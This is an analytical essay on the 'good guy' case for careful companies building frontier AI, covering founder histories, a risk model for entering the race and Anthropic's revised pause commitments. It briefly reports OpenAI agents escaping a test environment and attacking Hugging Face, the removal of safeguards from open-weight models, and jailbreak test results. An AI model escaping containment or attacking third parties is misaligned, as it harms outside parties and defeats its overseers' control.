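# Building Aligned AI to Counter Hostile AI: The "Good Guy" Argument for Competing at the Frontier

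## What the claim says, and its different versions

The "good guy" argument is that careful people should build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) despite its dangers, because less careful people will build it anyway and good systems can then outdo or stop bad ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, both warn that AI could do enormous harm but keep developing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a form of the argument to explain why his company builds a technology it warns about.

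The "good guy" argument takes its name from a slogan used by American opponents of gun control, that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In 2026 several writers applied the slogan to AI. A columnist for the conservative site Townhall endorsed it outright in *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (2026). The columnist's good guys are private firms, which should build defensive AI or hire someone who does, because a human analyst probably cannot match the speed of an AI attack. The columnist also argues that regulation would slow these firms more than it would slow criminals, who would not comply. O'Malley's *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy* (2026) promotes his own case for using AI to fight AI. His reason is largely China, whose developers have trailed American ones by only months.

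David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, used the same comparison to attack Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wants to give everyone access to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans at nearly every task. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, Wroe wrote that the gun slogan expresses a principle about self-defence, but that gun death statistics don't support it as a way to reduce harm. He asked readers to imagine all 8.3 billion people holding very big guns. Zuckerberg himself prefers to talk about checks and balances, and his long August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, does not use the gun comparison.

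The idea predates these headlines. *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (Makridis, 2024) applied it to biodefence. Makridis, a former chief operating officer of the CIA, wanted governments to fund AI that detects dangerous pathogens early. He pointed to FELIX, an American intelligence programme whose software distinguishes genetically engineered threats from natural ones. This version of the claim is modest, because a pathogen detector works whether or not anyone wins a race to more powerful AI.

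### Are companies building AI to fight AI?

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. These developers mostly make general-purpose models. The same model can draft letters, write software and search code for security holes, and its skill at finding holes is as useful to attackers as to defenders. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, 2026).

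Some companies sell AI specifically for defence. Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The future is AI vs. AI* that Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have all introduced models for cybersecurity, and that the chipmaker Nvidia has announced a platform for monitoring AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and quarantining them if necessary. These products look for software flaws, recommend fixes and watch other programs, but none of them could defeat a hostile superintelligence.

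One improvised use of AI against AI came in July 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Hugging Face tried to assess the attack with American models, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. ASPI's *New Stop the World episodes* (2026) reports that opponents of regulation in the United States took the incident as a reason to loosen restrictions on American models, while safety experts took it as a reason for Washington and Beijing to agree on common safeguards.

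The companies' claims about the future go further than their products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI systems, if people direct them well, will probably be "among our best tools" for defence against AI that is carelessly built or turned to malicious ends. He gives the point one sentence in a long essay about slowing AI development. Most of his case for Anthropic's existence rests on the hope that a careful company's practices will spread to its competitors, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He also rejects the most common paraphrase of his position, writing that the race to the top "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than ...".

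That denial applies to a race against careless companies, but Amodei still argues for something very like a race against certain governments. A few paragraphs later he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". "Build the good AI before the bad one" is therefore a roughly accurate summary of Anthropic's account of geopolitics, but not of its account of the industry.

A Salon writer suspects the simpler motive of selling products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned energy utilities about an AI attack on the electricity grid while pitching OpenAI's products to them. A sales interest does not make the warning false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people without one.

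### Who the good guy is, and who the bad one

In the slogan about a good guy with a gun, only the person can be good or bad, because a gun has no aims. With AI, "good guy" can mean either a developer with good intentions or an aligned system, one that pursues what its developers and users intend. Writers switch between the two meanings.

Good intentions do not guarantee an aligned system. In a test run by OpenAI, the company's agents left the test and attacked a third party. A well-meaning developer also does not control what its customers do, so hostile actors can use its AI. According to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Iran had used its AI to attack American ships and that China had used it to surveil the Uyghur minority.

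Alignment is also ambiguous, because developers and users may want different things. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg wants agents to share their user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. Without those limits, an agent that emptied a stranger's bank account on a thief's instructions would count as aligned. The threat is therefore better described as hostile AI, meaning a system that acts against people's interests, either because it is misaligned or because someone directs it to do harm.

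Versions of the claim also differ in whether the bad guy is a misaligned AI, a criminal with AI, or a rival state with AI. These threats call for different defences.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, distinguishes people who use AI to break into systems from AI that breaks in on its own, "not even maliciously". He thinks the latter is potentially the most destabilising kind of AI hacking. Others doubt that it deserves its own category. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), two long-standing critics of environmental doom see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though they accept that software can do terrible damage without volition. This disagreement matters less to the good guy argument than it seems to, because if nobody ordered the attack, deterring or arresting bad people would not have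 prevented it, whether or not the agents had volition. The Townhall columnist overlooks this, citing Hugging Face as the leading example but concluding that a technology's danger depends on the people who use it.

Criminals are the most familiar threat. George Balston's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (RUSI, 2026) cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to help develop the exploit. Open-weight models make this threat harder to contain because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and the developer cannot take the copy back.

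Among rival states, who counts as the good guy depends on where one stands. American writers usually have China in mind as the bad guy. ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's best models, partly out of fear that someone would turn Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. The month before, the Trump administration had ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Mythos, so each government was treating the other side as the bad guy.

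People who share the slogan may differ considerably in their tolerance for these threats. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (The Daily Beast, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman said the world should accept some hacks and scams in exchange for AI's benefits while society builds resilience. He would not accept a serious loss of control to AI. Defenders can learn from a successful scam, but they may not get the chance to learn from a misaligned system that has escaped human control.

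### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five claims.

1. Others will build powerful AI whatever any one developer decides. Zuckerberg put this most flatly in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes: the question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".
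2. A careful builder changes the outcome, by taking the place of a worse one, by influencing the others, or by having a better system ready when people need it.
3. The careful builder can align its system in time, before the system is too capable to correct and before a careless rival gets there.
4. The good system can stop the bad one, or at least keep the damage small.
5. Competing does not add more risk than it removes.

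Much of the public debate goes straight from the first premise, that others will build powerful AI, to the conclusion. O'Malley's evidence that Chinese models are only months behind supports that premise, but it has no bearing on whether an American system could stop a Chinese one or whether anyone can align either.

The third premise matters most, because if it fails the careful company has built another hostile system. The argument needs safe AI to be possible in principle and also to be achieved on schedule. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post that Salon quotes. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, though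 he also said he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

Even sympathetic commentators disagree about the fourth premise. Two panellists on the podcast behind National Review's *Battle of the Bots* (2026) looked at the same run of technology outages, and one expects AI to leave cybersecurity "mostly solved" while the other expects "an endless war". Wroe's objection in Open Forum concerns the transition as much as the outcome, since there may be a period of carnage even if defenders eventually come out ahead.

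The fifth premise compares a world in which the careful company competes with one in which it stays out. Amodei accepts this comparison as the test. He says Anthropic's purpose was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. That harm has to be weighed against the benefit, and no one can observe a world without Anthropic to check which is larger.

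### Five versions

People who make the good guy argument rarely defend all five premises, because they are usually defending one of several different arguments.

The simplest version is replacement, which holds that somebody will occupy the frontier, so it should be somebody careful. This version doesn't require any AI system to fight another, so it doesn't need the fourth premise. It depends on the newcomer displacing a worse developer rather than joining it at the frontier.

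Amodei's "race to the top" argument is about improving rivals, and it depends on them copying safety practices for the sake of recruits, customers and reputation. It too requires no battle between AI systems, and it could succeed even if Anthropic's own models were never used to defend anyone.

In a far more ambitious version, one aligned system is more capable than all the others and prevents dangerous AI from appearing anywhere else. Here the third and fourth premises have to hold in their strongest form, because nothing would be left to correct a flaw in the winning system. Opponents describe this version most often. Zuckerberg denies that a single benevolent superintelligence could exist, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that safety measures that give more control to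 a "good" AI or reduce competition among providers could leave humanity under the control of AI or of a small unelected group.

Zuckerberg's alternative is a balance among many systems, in which each person's agent checks everyone else's. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, defends a similar position and would like developers to use each other's AI to check each other's AI. This view doesn't require a single good guy, only enough competing systems that none can dominate. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg had made safety a question of who holds power rather than whether people can control the systems. Naam partly concedes the point, saying he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". His case is therefore strongest against monopolists and tyrants, and it depends on misaligned AI being manageable.

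The last version is to build defensive AI tools that find software flaws, detect attacks or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Makridis and the Townhall columnist both argue for it. It requires the least trust in the AI, since a tool that only proposes repairs can be useful even if nobody would trust it to run anything. But it gives the weakest support to the companies' decision to compete at the frontier. After the safeguards on American models hindered its work, Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems with a model that it had not built and that anyone could download. Defensive uses justify building ever more capable systems only if defenders need the newest model and will have it before the attackers do.

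## The argument that someone worse would build it anyway

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all started with roughly the replacement version of the good guy argument, the counterfactual argument that someone worse would build powerful AI if they didn't. In 2015, OpenAI's founders hoped to improve on Google, and the founders of the later companies hoped mainly to improve on OpenAI.

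### OpenAI as an answer to Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes a May 2015 email to Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A reader could accept that nobody can stop AI from being developed and still want a reason to think that Google would do it worse.

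In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he blamed its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he gave a jury a more personal account ten years later. He said that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that he and Altman had wanted to keep AI away "from the bad guys". This is only Musk's side of a private conversation, and he gave it in a lawsuit he hoped to win.

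The founders also planned ways to be better than Google. Altman wanted a foundation to own the technology and safety to be "a first-class requirement". In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

When OpenAI launched that December, the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman together for the online magazine Backchannel and asked whether they would be arming a villain. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AI systems would probably restrain the occasional bad actor. He thought this was safer than having one system far more powerful than the rest. Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. OpenAI therefore began by arguing that it should develop advanced AI before Google did, and then spread the technology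 so widely that nobody could dominate.

The second argument met an objection within weeks. A correspondent, unnamed in the released emails, warned Musk that giving AI away might "increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, explained the worry to his colleagues. If AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers. Sutskever didn't dispute this, but replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, to which Musk answered "Yup".

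By September 2017 the founders were afraid of each other. During negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a fourth co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking.) They shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create one, but pointed out that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk left OpenAI in 2018.

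The 2026 trial did not settle who had been right. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was not a trial on AI's safety risks, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, CTV News reported, so it did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Musk did testify about his motives, saying he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which in his view then had all the money, computers and talent.

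### Anthropic and xAI as answers to OpenAI

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), a public statement of its reasoning, Anthropic argues that some dangers appear only in very capable models and that some safety techniques work only on them, so safety researchers need such models to study. The statement doesn't accuse OpenAI of anything. It also acknowledges a tension, since safety research must not hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

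The distrust of OpenAI is implicit. OpenAI already had frontier models and people working on safety, so a second company made sense only if its founders expected to run it better. Amodei thought this could make a difference because, he says, the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

In February 2023 Musk tweeted that OpenAI, which he had helped create as a counterweight to Google, was now a closed, "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Altman and Microsoft's chief executive both dispute that description, according to Fortune (2023). That July, after accusing OpenAI and Google of ignoring the risks to people, Musk launched xAI. He promised a "good AGI" as an alternative to theirs, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe,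 work with Twitter and Tesla*.

Musk's reasoning had the same two steps as Altman's email eight years earlier. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego. By this he meant training an AI to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, an untested hunch about alignment. During the trial, Gonzalez Rogers pointed out the tension, telling the lawyers that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same ...".

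A sympathetic reader can see this history as more careful developers steadily entering the field. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google might have led with no serious competitor and less public discussion of the dangers. A critic can see the same history as a race that kept gaining competitors. If Musk's testimony is accurate, Google had no counterbalance in 2015. By 2023 it faced three companies whose founders had all set out to do better than an existing developer, and Fortune (2023) quoted Musk saying that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

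The emails partly support the second reading, because OpenAI felt pressure to compete from the first weeks. Brockman hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group". Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, since $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to his new staff, and the next day OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency".

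Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the court that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Musk's side was paying him $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, but his point counts against xAI as much as against OpenAI.

### When joining the race lowers the risk

Both readings can be true, because a new company can be more careful than its rivals and still make them all hurry. A simple calculation shows when the benefit of its care outweighs the harm from the hurry.

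Let b be the chance of catastrophe if a careless builder wins the race to powerful AI, and a the lower chance if a careful builder wins. If only careless builders are competing, the risk is b. Now a careful company enters. It has a chance q of winning, but its entry adds d to the risk whoever wins, because everyone moves faster. The total risk becomes:

qa + (1 − q)b + d

This equals b − q(b − a) + d, so entry helps only if q(b − a) is greater than d.

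Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10 per cent, b is 30 per cent and q is 0.25. Before counting the extra haste, entry cuts the risk from 30 to 25 per cent, so the break-even value of d is 5 percentage points. If haste adds 3 points, the risk is 28 per cent and the founders were right to enter. If it adds 8 points, entry raises the risk to 33 per cent, even though the new company is only a third as risky as its rivals.

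The margin shrinks if the company turns out less careful than its founders intended. With *a* at 20 per cent, the break-even point falls to 2.5 points. Musk has made this kind of complaint about OpenAI. Whether or not it is fair, founders can't guarantee that their company will be as careful when it wins as when they started it.

The margin also shrinks when a careful company is already competing. A second careful company takes part of its chance of winning from the first, and that part does nothing for safety. If 10 points of a newcomer's 25 per cent chance come from another careful company, only the other 15 count, and the break-even point drops to 3. The case for entry therefore gets weaker with each careful company that joins, even if all of them are equally careful.

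Of the four quantities, only q can be estimated even roughly. Investors estimate it when they compare companies' money, computers, staff and results, though the estimate means little if nobody clearly wins. Estimates of a and b have no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on. An outsider can rank two companies by their safety practices, but nobody knows by how many percentage points the difference changes the chance of catastrophe. The quantity d is the hardest to estimate because it requires comparing the actual world with one in which the company never existed.

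Founders are also badly placed to judge whether they would be more careful than the people ahead of them, because anyone who starts an AI company for safety reasons already believes it. Musk believes this of himself but not of Altman, and OpenAI's lawyers described his lawsuit as "sour grapes". Each would call the other the careless builder, so they would disagree about the sign of b − a.

The calculation leaves out the race to the top, which would lower b even if the careful company never won.

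### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

A company already at the frontier faces the same trade-off when it considers whether to stop. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that matched levels of AI capability to required safeguards. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The commitment applied whether or not other companies did the same.

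Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

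In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations by itself. An appendix sets out what the company promises to do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
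| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that their own risks are contained | Match or exceed their level of safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The list omits the case in which a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or close behind, which is the situation the good guy argument is about. Anthropic does not promise to delay then. It still promises to publish safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It will also publish a report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

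In a post accompanying the policy, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for the change. One is that its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also says that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so loosely that compliance was easy, but decided that this would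 defeat the purpose.

These reasons explain why the promise would have been hard to keep, but they don't show that breaking it is safe. The old policy called for stopping if a company couldn't protect a dangerous model from theft. Only the claim that careless rivals would set the pace supports the conclusion that stopping would be worse, and it supports this more strongly for long pauses than for short ones. An indefinite pause could eliminate Anthropic's chance of winning, while a pause of a few weeks would hardly change it.

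Critics can say that Anthropic gave up a binding promise. Its defenders can reply that the pledge was never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that the company might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But if they are right, the old pledge was also less impressive, since Anthropic removed it before it became hard to keep.

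The new condition has its own weaknesses. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. The company is also most likely to slow down when no rival is close, which is when it has the least reason to rush. If every frontier company adopted the same rule, none would have to pause in a close race, even if all of them would prefer a general pause, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times, and version 3.4 (July 2026) still lists the appendix on competitors.

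### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different promise in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

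There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied this clause. The closest episode was in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and, according to Reuters, approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined. The board made that approach because it had lost confidence in Altman, and Anthropic was not on the verge of AGI.

It is hard to see what would trigger the clause. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and is close to success. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off, which falls short of claiming a better-than-even chance. OpenAI would also have to declare a competitor both safer than it feared and closer to the goal than OpenAI itself. The companies in this history were started by people who had reached the opposite conclusion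 about a competitor.

The two promises would complement each other if both companies kept them. OpenAI would stop competing with a careful leader, and without a close rival that leader would have the room Anthropic's policy requires for slowing down. A third company that had made neither promise could still spoil the arrangement by catching up.

### How inevitable is powerful AI?

In his email, Altman defends the claim that someone will build powerful AI eventually. The counterfactual argument needs the much stronger claim that someone worse will build it at about the same time, because a company that brings powerful AI forward by several years changes when it arrives as well as who builds it.

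Money limits how many developers can reach the frontier. In 2017 an internal OpenAI update estimated that Google's main AI team had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. The update's writer thought that less than $10 billion in hardware would eventually be enough to build AGI. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that both sides at the trial agreed that building AI took enormous amounts of money. Few organisations can raise such sums, and a small number of companies is easier to regulate than a large one.

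Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reached the frontier from nothing, which suggests that if one company refused to build frontier AI, another would soon take its place. They are weak evidence that someone would have built it anyway, though, because they are not independent of each other. Musk and Amodei were both at OpenAI before they founded xAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI itself was founded out of a wish to beat Google. Had Altman and Musk decided against it in 2015, Anthropic and xAI might never have existed either. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would probably still be building AI, but with fewer competitors and perhaps more slowly.

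Some of the rivals' progress also came from the careful companies' own work. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Once they published it, any company with enough money had a good idea of how to spend it. Secrecy would not entirely solve this. When China announced its AI ambitions in 2017, Musk warned his colleagues that "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

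According to "Core Views", Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks later. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Its restraint delayed the public release of such a chatbot by a few months at most, which supports the view that someone else would have released one anyway. But Google's quick response also shows how much one company's release can hurry the others. If Anthropic had released Claude first, it might have started the same rush half a year earlier.

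The companies' claims of inevitability also depend on one another. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton objected that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", according to Fortune (2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem", the same term that Anthropic used three years later to justify its new policy. In a collective action problem, each party keeps going because it expects the others to, and all of them could stop if they could agree to do so and check that everyone complied. Amodei calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable", and in the same essay he criticises the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. The belief that a race is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling if every company that holds it joins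 the race.

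## How a careful company is supposed to make its rivals safer

Amodei expects the race to the top to reduce risk even if Anthropic never builds the most powerful AI first, because rivals that copy its safety practices become less dangerous. In his November 2026 essay, he describes several ways this can happen. Anthropic publishes its safety methods and other companies use them. It adopts responsible practices that attract good staff, so competitors adopt them too. Customers and journalists sometimes start asking for the same practices. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of its own risks, which should help the public oversee the industry.

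He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety work to avoid falling behind.

### Published methods

The most successful published safety method is older than Anthropic. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, described how to train an AI system on people's judgements about which of two results is better. They wanted AI to do what people intend even when nobody can write the goal as a formula. Most chatbot developers now use some version of this method. But companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it also made chatbots far more useful, and a safety method that only costs money is harder to spread.

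OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, in a joint exercise whose results they published in August 2025. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude models were good at keeping their hidden instructions secret but did worse than two of OpenAI's models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Claude often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more things up. Neither company's models were safer in every respect, so each company had something to learn, though the results don't show whether either changed its models afterwards.

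OpenAI, like Anthropic, has set an example for other companies. In *AI #196*, thezvi reported that OpenAI released figures in November 2026 on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had improved over time. OpenAI asked other companies to publish their own figures and suggested using perplexity to monitor the speed of AI progress.

### Staff and customers

Amodei's best evidence is a story about hiring. He says many recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He doesn't say what X was or which companies copied it, so outsiders can't check his account. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but warns that candidates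 who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much X mattered to them, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits want.

Staff can also leave. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its supposedly more careful rival, Anthropic, resigned publicly. He had concluded that the difference between them wasn't enough, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. His colleague Evan Hubinger shares much of his fear but thinks Anthropic is trying its best, so even safety-minded staff disagree about which company is worth working for.

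Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argued that he had repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and disagreed with him only about the remedy. Anthropic would let outsiders inspect it whatever others did, but any slowdown depended on other companies and governments. Anthropic has since gone a little further. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects would continue.

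Amodei says only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. The Pentagon, a very large customer, has pushed the other way. It demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies. Yet between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use and sought defence work, as xAI and the French company Mistral were already doing. Here a customer rewarded companies for relaxing a restriction they had once presented as responsible, though people who want democracies to have military AI won't call this a race to the bottom.

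### Risk reports and the cost of leading

Anthropic's risk reports have given outsiders something to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on evidence the public couldn't see: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

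In November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It based this on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. METR's team had some disagreements, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

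The public learned that the company calling for a slowdown was speeding up. Amodei admits that a lead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also makes the whole field move faster.

The earlier calculation about entering the race can include this influence. There, q was the careful newcomer's chance of winning, a and b were the risks if a careful or a careless company won, and d was the risk added by haste. Let r be the amount by which the newcomer's example lowers the risk from a careless winner. Entering the race now reduces the total risk if:

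q(b − a) + (1 − q)r > d

The factor (1 − q) appears because rivals' improved safety matters only if one of them wins. With the earlier figures, including q = 0.25, the break-even value of d was 5 percentage points. It rises to 8 points if the newcomer's example also makes a careless winner 4 points safer.

Amodei says a bigger lead increases both r and d. It presumably increases q as well. But he also says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Thezvi objects that if Anthropic can set a good example from second place, it doesn't need to be first, and that by racing to superintelligence it encourages others to do the same. He also thinks Anthropic's current safety standard, the "top" that others are supposed to reach, is badly inadequate, so on his view r is small even when rivals copy it. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up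 revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Nobody has measured r or d, so we can't tell from the record who is right.

### The spread of safety frameworks

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no other company had a framework like it. Other leading developers then wrote their own, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. Like Anthropic's, all of these frameworks tie safeguards to a model's abilities.

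This is the best evidence for the race to the top, but governments also had a part in it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many companies promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta and xAI produced theirs that month. The Future of Life Institute notes that all five companies published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic may have shown lawmakers what to ask for, which would count in its favour, but legal pressure is a different mechanism from competition for staff and customers.

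The frameworks vary a great deal. Seven outside experts graded companies for the institute's July 2026 index. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with defined risk levels, a responsible officer and outside reviews, and gave it a B-. OpenAI received a C+, although its leaders can override its safety advisory group. The experts gave Google DeepMind a C, praising its security levels but criticising it for leaving unclear who makes decisions. Meta, which received a C-, had analysed threats well but hadn't given its board power over releases. xAI received a D because it set some thresholds but named nobody with authority to enforce them. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no framework.

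### What the ratings show

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first overall with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

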